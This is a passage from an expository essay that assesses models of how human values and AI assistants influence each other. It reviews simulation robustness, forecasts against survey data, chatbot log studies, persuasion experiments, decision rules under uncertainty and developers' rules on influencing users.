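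### When formatting changes the result

Simulations with language models are also sensitive to choices that wouldn't matter in an equation. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The prompt described both agents as strategic players who want to maximise their payoff. The researchers changed only the layout of this description.

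GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap between layouts was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who had tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that layout hardly mattered. Other choices, such as how the agents saw the history of the game, made little difference in GPT-5.2.

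A human reader would take the paragraph and the list to mean the same thing, so this sensitivity is not to a parameter or to the model's structure. The experiment is about cooperation, and although Ye and colleagues also simulated an echo chamber, they kept every agent's opinion fixed, so neither simulation shows that belief change is equally fragile. Still, anyone who wants to rely on the lock-in simulation should first reword its prompts and repeat it with other language models, because its eight runs varied the topics and starting opinions instead.

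### Which use gains most

Larooij and Törnberg think a social simulation can be informative either by matching a real case closely or by being so simple that we understand why it behaves as it does. They doubt that language-model agents can do either, because the agents are hard to calibrate and nobody fully understands how they produce their answers. *DEBATE* makes matching real cases look more promising, though only for short conversations between people.

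The lock-in simulation shows that a group can converge on an extreme view even when its members read and write ordinary language and no formula sets how far their views move. This is direct evidence of what can happen in groups of AI agents. It shows that the same could happen in groups of people only if people could plausibly respond as these agents did, and the agents were prompted to defer more than many people would.

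Language-model agents can also help test a mechanism, because they are a structurally different model of the same process. If a result holds in both kinds of model, how much support it gains depends on which way the agents are biased. Untrained agents agree too readily, so their convergence is weak evidence for lock-in. If they kept disagreeing despite this tendency, that would be stronger evidence against lock-in.

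The direction of the error is harder to guess for the claim that strong influence slows people down. Overly responsive agents would follow an outdated assistant too closely, but they might also react too quickly to news that conditions had changed. A fair test would need agents fine-tuned on repeated conversations between people and an AI, including some in which the AI is out of date. It would also need several language models and a comparison group without an assistant.

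Forecasting currently benefits least from using language models in place of people. A forecast has to get the amount of change right as well as the direction, and the *DEBATE* twins came close to the human amount only after training on hundreds of similar human discussions. A forecaster would need comparable data on people who use AI assistants, and could use that data to fit a simple equation instead.

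## Using a model to forecast

Researchers who fitted an equation to data on AI users would still have to show that it can forecast. "Different Modelling Purposes", which distinguishes seven purposes, sets a demanding standard for prediction. A predictive model must reliably anticipate data that the modeller doesn't yet know, and do so accurately enough to be useful.

### What counts as a forecast

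Fitting known data is not enough to show that a model can forecast. Modellers often hold back part of their data, fit the model to the rest and test it on the part they held back, but this is a fair test only if they do it once. A modeller who sees the model fail can adjust it and try again until it passes, and journals are more likely to publish the version that passed. In 1983, the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested economic models on new data, and most of them failed.

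A model needs more than one successful prediction to be reliable, and the modeller has to state the conditions under which it works so that others know when to trust it. How accurate it must be depends on the decision. A developer choosing an influence strength needs to know roughly how far users will fall behind, while for other decisions the direction of change may be enough. The methodologists therefore also accept predictions of a pattern, such as a trend that turns downward, as long as anyone can check them afterwards.

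People often use "predict" more loosely, for anything a model outputs. In this sense, the equations of Tomašev and colleagues predict that a personal assistant adds 20 steps of lag at the default settings. To turn that into a forecast, someone would have to decide how long a step lasts, measure the influence strength and learning rate of a real assistant, pick a value that surveys can track, and then publish the expected change before collecting the survey data.

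### Four opinion models against survey data

No one seems to have tested a co-evolution model in this way. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026) reports a similar test of four models in which people influence only one another. The Deffuant model, in which people meet in pairs, and the Hegselmann-Krause model, in which everyone updates at once, both use bounded confidence. The third model takes its rule from experimental data. In the fourth, the Duggins model, people differ in how intolerant, susceptible and conformist they are.

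Each model uses the opinions from one survey wave to forecast those in the next. The researchers tuned the models on early waves and tested them on later ones. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance people would have to move along the opinion scale to turn the forecast into the real distribution.

An error of 1.1 is hard to interpret on its own, so they compared it with the error of a null model, which simply forecasts that the next wave will be the same as the last. The score is

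$$V = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{null model's error}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, a model that does as well as the null model scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For example, if the null model's error is 0.4 and the model's is 0.3, the score is 0.25. The null model's error equals the total change in opinions from wave to wave, which the researchers call opinion drift.

They began with simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Each model generated 100 datasets with 1,000 people and ten time steps. They then reran each model with the same settings that had produced its data, and the null model still forecast more accurately in some cases. Suppose only one pair of people meets between two waves. The null model is wrong about that pair. The true model picks pairs at random, so it probably changes a different pair and is wrong about both.

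A model can beat the null model only if there is some opinion drift. The Hegselmann-Krause model needs hardly any drift, and the experimentally derived model needs much more. The Duggins model draws new personality traits for everyone in every run, and even with the correct settings it did worse than the null model in 72% of runs.

Next, the researchers hid the settings and had an optimisation program search for them using only the first five time steps. When opinions had moved enough, the program's settings forecast about as well as the true ones, although the Duggins model remained too random to forecast reliably. When opinions had barely moved, or when the researchers had added a lot of noise, the program "froze" the models by reducing the number of meetings or the confidence limit to almost zero, so nobody changed their mind and each forecast copied the previous wave.

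For the real test, Moor-Smith and Carpentras used the European Social Survey, which has asked people about their attitudes every two years since 2002. Answers to most questions changed little, so they chose six variables with a total drift of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1:

- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration in the UK
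- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland

The scores clustered around zero for every model and variable. The program mostly froze the models again, and none of them consistently forecast better than assuming that nothing changes.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinions don't seem to follow the dynamics of any of the four models. One reason is that people in the Deffuant model can't shift their average opinion by influencing each other, and neither can the paired language models in the study by Brockers and colleagues. The Deffuant model therefore can't predict a fall in Slovenians' average trust in the United Nations, whatever its settings. None of the four models has an input for outside events such as a recession, a scandal or a change of government, which may cause much of the change that surveys detect. A widely used AI assistant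 would be another outside influence.

Noise may also have hidden some real dynamics. A drift of 0.3 over the ten intervals between survey rounds averages only 3% of the scale per interval. Each round samples a new set of 1,500 people, so sampling error alone would produce an apparent change of about 1% per interval.

The study is also limited to four models, none of which includes an AI. Because the survey doesn't follow individuals, it can't detect changes that cancel out, such as two people swapping opinions. The score penalises very random models, even if real opinion change is random too. The survey answers were already public, so a model that had done well would still have needed testing on a later wave.

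The simulated tests also show that when opinions move little, even the model that generated the data can fail to beat the null model, so failing doesn't prove that a model's mechanism is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues could be right that outdated assistants slow people down, even if they can't forecast anyone's values better than someone who assumes no change.

### A year of chatbot conversations

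Qiu and colleagues made a weaker prediction, but about a real AI. If people and chatbots reinforce each other's ideas, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink over time. The trend should also turn downward whenever a new version of the chatbot, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one. They predicted the direction and dates of these changes, but not their size.

They tested it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models. Their version contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the text. They arranged these in a tree that groups narrow topics into broader ones. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics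 or religion.

The diversity measure takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster in the tree that contains both. If most pairs share a small cluster, users are writing about similar things. The score runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

The researchers then looked for a sudden bend in the diversity trend on the days when the site switched to a new version. Most other influences, such as user growth, change gradually, so a bend on exactly that day suggests that the update caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates they could study, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5. The result for the last GPT-3.5 update was less robust, because only two of six measures showed a significant downturn and one pointed upward.

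Over the whole year, discussion of morality, politics and religion became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may also discover new uses for a chatbot over time, which would counteract any narrowing.

They also checked whether individual users changed, by following the most active 1% and controlling for factors such as date and language. The estimated effect of an update was negative on all six measures but significant on only two, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. A strict correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which neither result meets. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, the p-value was 0.07, and on another the effect was practically zero. Because all six measures describe much the same conversations, six negative results are weaker evidence than they would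 be if the measures were independent.

Even a clear drop could have several explanations. A new version may answer differently, appeal to different people or suit a narrower set of tasks. The test also can't show that the new version learned from people the old one had influenced, which a feedback loop would require. And people who raise fewer topics haven't necessarily changed their values. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur.

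No one seems to have directly replicated the result, but two other studies of chat logs help in judging it. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. The average message became much more complex, but individual users changed little. Most of the increase came from new users who had different habits from the start.

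A trend in pooled data can therefore appear even if nobody changes. A new chatbot version could also shift the mix of users without influencing any of them. This makes the analysis of individual users the more important part of the lock-in test, but it is also the part with the weakest evidence. Hicke and Tomlinson find that WildChat users resemble the most active Copilot users and do far more programming and creative writing than typical Copilot users, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias.

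*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines how 7,955 WildChat users phrase their requests. Most settled into a few habitual phrasings within their first three to five conversations, but when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again. This is compatible with the lock-in result, because these users chose to try a different model and the study measured their wording, not their ideas. But it means a new model can loosen some habits, so we shouldn't assume every update narrows what people write.

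### Forecasting the AI's half of the loop

Forecasts have worked much better for AI systems that train on their own answers. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a measurable leaning, such as a preference for risky gambles. Each model then went through several rounds of the following loop:

1. The model writes six candidate answers to each prompt.
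2. A judge, for example the original version of the model, keeps the two answers it prefers.
3. The model trains on the answers that the judge kept.
4. The researcher measures the model's leaning again on new prompts.

The forecast adapts a formula from animal breeding. Breeders can estimate the next generation's traits from how much the animals vary and which ones they select as parents. In the AI loop, the value after the next round of training is roughly

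$$v_{next} \approx \bar{v} + s\,r$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average value of the candidate answers and $s$ is their spread, measured as a standard deviation. The remaining number, $r$, is the judge's agreement with the value, which is the correlation between what the judge prefers and how strongly an answer expresses that value.

Suppose the candidates average 0.5 on a scale from 0 for cautious to 1 for risky, with a spread of 0.3. If the judge leans toward risky answers, with an agreement of 0.5, the model should move to 0.65, and if the agreement is −0.5, it should move to 0.35. If all the candidates are equally risky, the spread is zero and the value stays the same, whatever the judge prefers.

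Breeders also multiply by a factor for how selective they are, which this formula leaves out. The omission makes little difference here because the factor is close to 1. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best two of six candidates average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who kept only the best answer in a hundred would need to include the factor, since it would then be about 2.5.

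Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher forecast the value at the end of each run with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for the null model. This is a score of 0.73 on the measure that Moor-Smith and Carpentras used, compared with about zero for the survey data, although the two tests measure error differently. A version with random noise also gave a range for each run that was meant to contain the final value 80% of the time and did so 89% of the time.

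The formula also correctly predicted the direction of change when the researcher intervened. In one run, the model had become almost as risk-seeking as the scale allows. The researcher then replaced the judge with one that always preferred the least risky answer, and the model became less risk-seeking. That was a single trial, and the whole experiment covered two small models, two leanings and short runs. The forecasts would be more convincing if they held up in a loop built by someone else.

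Still, the AI's half of the loop should be easier to forecast than the human half. Only the training data change the model, and the researcher can see every candidate answer, including the rejected ones. The researcher can also restart the same model from the same point to measure how much of the outcome is due to chance, and can measure the model's values without changing them. With people, we don't know which views they considered and dropped, what else influenced them, or what they would have thought without the AI.

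The values in the experiment also moved a long way, which makes a forecast of no change much easier to beat. They had shifted by 0.43 on average by the end of a run, while the European survey variables could qualify with an average change of 0.03 every two years.

This success may not carry over to a loop in which users are the judges. Most of the remaining error came from changes in the judge's agreement during a run as it evaluated different answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random numbers, these changes were enough to send some values up and others down. If the judges were people, their agreement could also change because the AI had influenced their preferences. A model of co-evolution has to get that influence right, but first-round measurements can't capture it.

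### What researchers can now measure

Researchers now have much better estimates of how strongly an AI can influence people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. This raised agreement with the position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

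This number depends on the model and how developers train it. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size shifted people by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The choice between a shared and a personal assistant may therefore depend more on which views the assistant conveys than on how much more persuasive personalisation makes it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that newer models were more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Influence strength therefore depends partly on the format of the conversation, so a developer could change the strength without retraining the model.

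Several experiments have also measured how long the effects last. In the small study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift people's moral judgements. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that spoke for one political side but sometimes took an unexpected position.

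| What the AI changed | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% of the initial effect |
| Political attitudes (2026) | 10 months (median) | 1.9 of 12.9 points, or about 14% |
| Donations to charity | 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
| Moral judgements | 2 weeks | An effect at least as large as at first |
| Political polarisation | More than 2 weeks | No lasting effect |

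The study of moral judgements is the exception, but its follow-up had only 47 participants, and the result was barely significant after the researchers excluded two outliers.

The two results on political attitudes are hard to reconcile with a simple updating rule in which a fixed share of each shift fades every month. If 40% is left after one month, only about 0.01% should be left after ten. For 14% to be left after ten months, about 82% would have to be left after one. The experiments used different AI models and issues, and the ten-month effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. But under this rule, even a 0.4-point effect implies that about 70% was left after one month. People seem to lose most of the shift quickly and keep a small part of it for a long time, so a model would need at least two rates of fading.

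A forecast can change greatly depending on how long after a conversation the assistant's effect is measured. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, the lag that an assistant adds is proportional to its influence strength. A modeller who based that strength on the effect right after a conversation would forecast almost seven times as much added lag as one who used the effect ten months later.

These experiments also measure something slightly different from influence strength in the model. Their AI systems were instructed to argue for a particular position, not to act on their understanding of the user's own values. An assistant that helps someone write emails may influence them much less, or in ways they never notice.

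Attitudes may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. Those that changed attitudes most were not generally those that changed behaviour most. In a further experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. A forecast could therefore be right about what people say they value but wrong about what they do.

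Some newer work covers more of the loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) estimates influence in both directions in conversations where a person and a chatbot reinforce false beliefs. The chatbot's influence on the person remained detectable for nine messages, and the person's influence on the chatbot for four. The study covers only influence within conversations, not what the next version of the chatbot learns from them. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset follows people who discussed the same topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks. Researchers could use it to test whether later conversations add to the effect of earlier ones.

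Other inputs are still missing. Developers know how often they retrain their systems, but may not know how quickly an assistant's picture of a user becomes outdated. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how fast people adapt their values through their own experience, and there is no agreed way to measure the best values $E$.

### From one conversation to a society

Even a perfect estimate of one conversation's effect would not be enough to predict the effect of many. Suppose each conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 points and someone has 20 over several years. If the effects add up, this person moves 38 points. If each new conversation only refreshes the effect of the last one, they move 1.9 points. If half the conversations argue for the opposite view, they may not move at all. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question in their 2026 paper.

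The effect on a population also depends on how many people have such conversations. In these experiments, paid participants talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes. If only one person in ten did this by choice, the direct effect on average opinion would be a tenth as large. According to the 2026 paper, exposure to digital content tends to vary far more than the content's persuasiveness, so a forecaster may learn more from usage data than from a more precise estimate of persuasion.

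We would also need to know what people would have done without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration might otherwise have read a newspaper that moved them just as far in the same direction. The experiments compare a persuasive conversation with one about a neutral topic, which is a sensible way to isolate the AI's effect. But if AI mostly replaces other sources of influence, adding up the measured effects would overstate how much AI changes society.

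People then talk to each other. Under an averaging rule, those who have changed their minds move their friends' opinions closer to their own, while under a repulsion rule they may move some friends' opinions further away. Developers also decide whether the next model learns from the changed opinions or filters them out, and they may redesign an assistant if it appears to be influencing people too much. A forecast of lock-in could therefore turn out wrong because developers acted on it.

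## What would make a model fit to guide a decision

The co-evolution models have not yet forecast how anyone's values will change, but a developer can sometimes decide without a forecast. Choosing between a shared and a personal assistant only requires a ranking, and a model can rank them correctly even if all its numbers are wrong. In the two-camp example, however, the ranking depends on the updating rule.

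### Choosing when the rule is unknown

The two camps in that example started 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer wants to avoid a wide gap but doesn't know which of the four rules its users follow. The table repeats the ten-round gaps and adds the regret, which is how much wider each gap is than it would have been with the better assistant for that rule.

| Updating rule | Gap, shared | Gap, personal | Regret, shared | Regret, personal |
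|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Averaging with an anchor | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Repulsion | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.535 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.165 |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 |

Analysts call this kind of problem deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), from the policy research institute RAND, uses the term for decisions where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are or how to value the outcomes. There are several procedures for making such decisions.

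Under equal weighting, a developer treats every rule as equally likely and picks the option with the lowest average harm. That is the shared assistant, at 0.535 against 0.6 for the personal assistant. Under minimax regret, the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the shared assistant, at 0.4 against 0.54. A developer who mainly wants to avoid the worst case compares only the largest gaps and picks the personal assistant, at 0.6 against 1.0.

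These answers depend on which rules the modeller lists and how they are counted. Under equal weighting, if the abrupt and smooth versions of repulsion count as two rules, the shared assistant's average rises to 0.628 and the personal assistant does better. The worst case depends on a single entry, however unlikely, so a longer list can change it. Under reinforcement, where agreement makes people more extreme, the personal assistant's gap reaches 0.96, and its advantage in the worst case almost disappears.

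How harm grows with the gap can matter more than which procedure is used. So far, a gap of 1.0 has counted as less than twice as bad as a gap of 0.6, but two camps at opposite extremes may be far worse than two that disagree moderately. If harm grows with the square of the gap, all three procedures favour the personal assistant.

If the harm is lost diversity, measured by how far the gap falls below its original 0.6, the developer doesn't need any of these procedures. The personal assistant loses no diversity under any of the four rules, while the shared one loses some under only two. The personal assistant is therefore never worse and is better under two rules, which decision theorists call dominance.

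Lempert and colleagues recommend using models to improve the options as well as to rank them. Analysts run each option through many models, look for the conditions under which it fails, and redesign it. The shared assistant fails only under repulsion, and this can be detected after one round, when the gap is 0.72 under repulsion and 0.6 or less under the other three rules. A developer could start with the shared assistant, measure the gap after one round, and switch everyone to personal assistants if it has widened.

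The final gaps would then be 0.06, 0.48, 0.6 and 0.72. Their average is 0.465 and the largest regret is 0.12, so this option beats both original ones under equal weighting and minimax regret. Its worst case is still worse than the personal assistant's, but the developer could try the first round on 5% of users. Under repulsion, the gap would then widen by 0.12 only for those users.

This plan could fail if the developer's survey is too noisy to detect a change of 0.12. Even if the survey detects it, switching assistants only prevents further damage, because people who hear their own views repeated have no reason to move back.

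### What an experiment is worth

The developer could also try to find out which rule applies. Suppose only averaging and repulsion are in play and the harm is again the gap itself. If $p$ is the probability of repulsion, the expected gap with a shared assistant is

$$0.06\,(1-p) + 1.0\,p = 0.06 + 0.94\,p$$

The gap with personal assistants is 0.6 either way. The two choices are equally good when $p = 0.54/0.94$, or about 57%. The shared assistant is better below that value, and the personal one above it.

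An experiment has value only if its result could change the choice. At $p = 50\%$, the developer would pick the shared assistant and expect a gap of 0.53. An experiment that revealed the rule with certainty would let them pick the shared assistant under averaging and the personal one under repulsion, for an expected gap of $0.5 \times 0.06 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.33$. The experiment is therefore worth 0.20 on the opinion scale. One that identifies the rule correctly only 80% of the time is worth less:

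| Probability of repulsion beforehand | Choice without an experiment | Value of a perfect experiment | Value of one that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Shared | 0.04 | 0 |
| 50% | Shared | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 57% | Either | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 90% | Personal | 0.05 | 0 |

The zeros arise because a developer who is already fairly sure would make the same choice whatever the imperfect experiment found. If a developer initially gives repulsion a 10% probability, a result in its favour would raise that to only 31%, well below the 57% needed to change the choice. Research on the updating rule is therefore worth most to people who are close to undecided. To compare its value with its cost, they would also have to put a price on narrowing the gap.

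In the calculation, each camp starts 0.3 away from the shared assistant, so researchers could begin by testing that distance instead of measuring the whole updating rule. They could have an AI state a view 0.3 away from a participant's own and see whether the participant moves toward it or away. The Dutch experiment by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache favours the shared assistant, but it tested single written arguments, not conversations with an AI.

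### Conditions for a useful ranking

The two-camp example suggests five conditions that a model should meet before a developer acts on it:

1. The model includes the options that the developer can really choose between.
2. The ranking of those options is the same under every plausible updating rule, or someone can test which rule applies.
3. The quantities that determine the ranking correspond to things the developer can measure.
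4. The modeller states what counts as harm and how fast it grows.
5. The developer can notice a mistake and reverse the choice before it does much damage.

A strong result on one condition can make up for a weak one on another. A small, reversible trial needs less support from a model than a permanent change for all users does. If one option dominates the other, the developer doesn't need to know how likely each rule is.

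A ranking that meets all five conditions is sometimes still not enough. If the assistant that narrows the gap is also less useful or more expensive, the developer needs to know how much it narrows the gap, which requires something closer to a forecast.

### Epidemic thresholds as a precedent

Epidemiologists have used a simple model to guide decisions for decades. In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), Kermack and McKendrick studied how an infection spreads through a population and why it can die out before everyone has caught it. In the modern form of their argument, one case infects $R_0$ other people on average when everyone is susceptible. When only a share $s$ is susceptible, it infects $R_0 s$. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, so vaccination can prevent outbreaks if it protects a share of people greater than

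$$1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

For measles, epidemiologists often put $R_0$ between 12 and 18, which means protecting 92% to 94% of the population.

This model meets the conditions fairly well. Vaccination appears in it directly, by reducing $s$. The threshold differs in more detailed models, but in those too an infection dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case. Researchers can estimate $R_0$ from how fast an outbreak grows, without tracing every contact. Hardly anyone disputes that fewer measles cases are better, and researchers can soon tell from case counts whether a vaccination programme is failing.

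The formula has misled people when they forgot its assumptions, one of which is that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose 95% of a country's population is protected against a disease with an $R_0$ of 15, but only half of one close-knit community is. If people there mostly meet one another, each case will at first infect about 7.5 others, and nobody could tell this from the national figure.

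For COVID-19, the simple formula gave a herd immunity threshold of 60%, assuming an $R_0$ of 2.5. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) calculated that the threshold could be as low as 43% if people gained immunity through infection and differed in age and social activity, because the most active people tend to catch the virus first. In Manaus, Brazil, researchers estimated from blood donations that about three quarters of people had caught the virus by October 2020, yet a severe second wave followed within months. The estimate may have been too high, immunity may have faded, and a new variant was spreading, none of which the simple formula takes into account.

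The lock-in theorem of Qiu and colleagues has the same form, where the number of users multiplied by the two levels of trust plays the role of $R_0$. But the theorem lacks a measurement of that number and an equivalent of the case count. A developer might get a rough equivalent of the case count by tracking a distinctive claim from the assistant's answers into users' messages and then into the next version's answers. It would be a warning sign if the claim became more common with each cycle and no outside source explained its spread.

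### Applying the conditions to adaptive alignment

The clearest design recommendation from these models is adaptive alignment, Tomašev and colleagues' proposal that an assistant reduce its influence while its user lags behind changing conditions.

On the first condition, the paper compares adaptive influence with strong fixed influence but leaves out the option of no influence, which does best in its two basic equations. The argument for restoring influence must therefore rest on a benefit that the equations omit, such as the consistency that, according to the paper, strong personalisation provides when conditions are stable.

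This gap matters as soon as someone tries to build the system. If the assistant measures a constant distance $d$ between the user and the best values $E$, the adaptive rule settles at an influence of

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{target}}{1 + (\eta/\kappa)\,d^2}$$

where $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are the rates at which influence weakens and recovers. Suppose that $\eta$ is ten times $\kappa$ and the normal influence is 0.5. If a faulty signal gives a distance of 0.3 for a user who is fully up to date, the assistant's influence falls to about 0.26. In the basic equations, this false alarm costs nothing. In practice, the user may find that an assistant they relied on no longer keeps to their preferences. The model therefore can't help a developer decide how sensitive the signal should be.

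The ranking also currently fails the second condition. It reverses if the assistant's outdated picture repels users, or if enough of the assistant's influence consists of telling them about current conditions. Researchers could test both possibilities but haven't yet.

Measurement is harder still, because a real system would need to estimate the distance to $E$ from indirect signals. The obvious signals are a user correcting the assistant more often, abandoning it or behaving differently. These compare the user with the assistant's picture of the user, so they would miss a trust trap, in which both are out of date. A useful signal has to come from outside the pair, such as a new job, a change in the law or a move to another city.

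Such signals are more informative about some preferences than others. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. If a user moves to a new city, an assistant can safely stop assuming they want to avoid a particular road on the way to work. No comparable event shows that someone's commitment to honesty is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues note that influence probably doesn't apply equally to all values. A developer could therefore let the assistant adapt quickly on practical matters and leave the deeper layers for the user to revise.

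This limit would also reduce the value-judgement problem. If constant surveillance became normal at work, an AI following the full form of adaptive alignment might treat an employee's attachment to privacy as a lag, and withdraw its support just when the pressure to give in was greatest.

The last condition would be hard to meet for gradual changes in users' values, even though developers can reverse a software change quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A gradual change in users' values wouldn't trigger a content flag, so the developer would have to compare users with and without adaptive alignment over months to detect it.

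These surveys can affect the result. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and that the wording can change the answer. Both groups would need the same questions, and comparing them with a third group that answered only at the end would show whether the earlier surveys had influenced anyone.

Adaptive alignment in its full form therefore isn't ready to guide a product. Updating the assistant's picture of its user more often is simpler and works better. The table shows how many steps the user lags behind during steady change, under two assumptions about how users respond. Without an assistant, the lag is 20 steps.

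| How users respond to the assistant | Slow updating ($\lambda = 0.1$) | Fast updating ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| They move toward its picture ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 40 | 22 |
| They move away from it ($\alpha = -0.05$) | 10 | 19 |

Fast updating brings the lag close to 20 steps in both cases. It gives up a possible benefit if the assistant repels people, but the outcome no longer depends much on an untested assumption. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, describe one kind of robustness as giving up some of the best possible performance to be less sensitive to broken assumptions.

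Faster updating also doesn't require the assistant to know $E$. Its main limit, apart from the risk of swinging back and forth, is that it wouldn't protect someone like Bob, whose preferences the AI has changed.

### What developers and regulators do now

Developers already have rules about influencing users' views. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its assistant, Claude, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on political questions. It may still share its views and call false claims false. Companies that build products on Claude can switch off the balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice.

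Anthropic bases these rules on respect for people's ability to reason for themselves and on Claude's potential influence on society. Because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them toward its own views could have a far larger effect than one person doing the same, and could make people's views more alike. Anthropic cites no formal model for these arguments.

Simple arithmetic supports the argument from scale. Suppose a thousand people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser leans in a random direction. The leanings mostly cancel out, so their average is typically about 3% as large as a single adviser's leaning. If they all consult the same assistant, its leaning doesn't cancel out. The argument doesn't require a particular number for how persuasive the assistant is, but whether people move toward its leaning or away from it still depends on the updating rule.

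Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to respond to whether the AI deserves it. The lock-in theorem lacks this condition, because its users keep trusting an AI that is wrong. A model could help by showing how quickly trust would have to fall for beliefs to recover.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes emphasising viewpoints selectively, leaving out relevant facts and refusing to discuss controversial topics. On most moral questions, the assistant should describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, but it should state plainly that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery are wrong.

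OpenAI's reasons are also matters of principle. It considers forming opinions a core part of autonomy and identity, and it writes that the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It concedes that neutrality may be controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong. OpenAI lists later revisions to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, on subjects such as conversations with teenagers and false premises, but it mentions no change to these two rules in its summaries.

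The co-evolution models are of little use to either company yet, because most of them leave out the option both have chosen, which is to have the assistant present several opinions. In the two-camp example, the assistant states only one. We can add that option by having a shared assistant present both camps' current views in every round, each with half the usual pull. The gaps after ten rounds are then exactly the same as before (0.06, 0.48, 0.6 and 1.0).

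Whether presenting both sides has the same effect as stating a moderate view depends on the threshold. If repulsion starts at 0.35 instead of 0.25, a moderate statement brings the camps together, but presenting both sides still drives them to the ends of the scale, because the opposing view is 0.6 away. A real assistant would also explain the reasons for each view, which might make the opposing one less repellent. A developer would need to know how people respond to balanced explanations, and a model with one number per opinion can't represent those explanations.

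Regulators may create more demand for such models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with a safety chapter covering the most advanced models. Developers who sign that chapter commit to building scenarios for serious risks, modelling those risks with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. They must always consider four risks, including harmful manipulation, described in the Code as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour.

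Co-evolution models could help with the scenarios. The lock-in theorem, for example, describes how honest users and an honest AI can reach a false belief, which someone looking only for deliberate deception would miss. The models can't yet supply the estimates of probability and severity. Unintended lock-in fits the Code's definition of manipulation poorly, since nobody in the theorem strategically distorts anything, so a developer would probably have to identify it as an additional risk to society.

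### Acting early or waiting

Some researchers would rather act before anyone has validated a model. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so developers should measure and govern that influence. On this view, a developer who leaves an assistant unchanged has still chosen how strongly it influences people and how often it updates, and no validated model supports those choices either.

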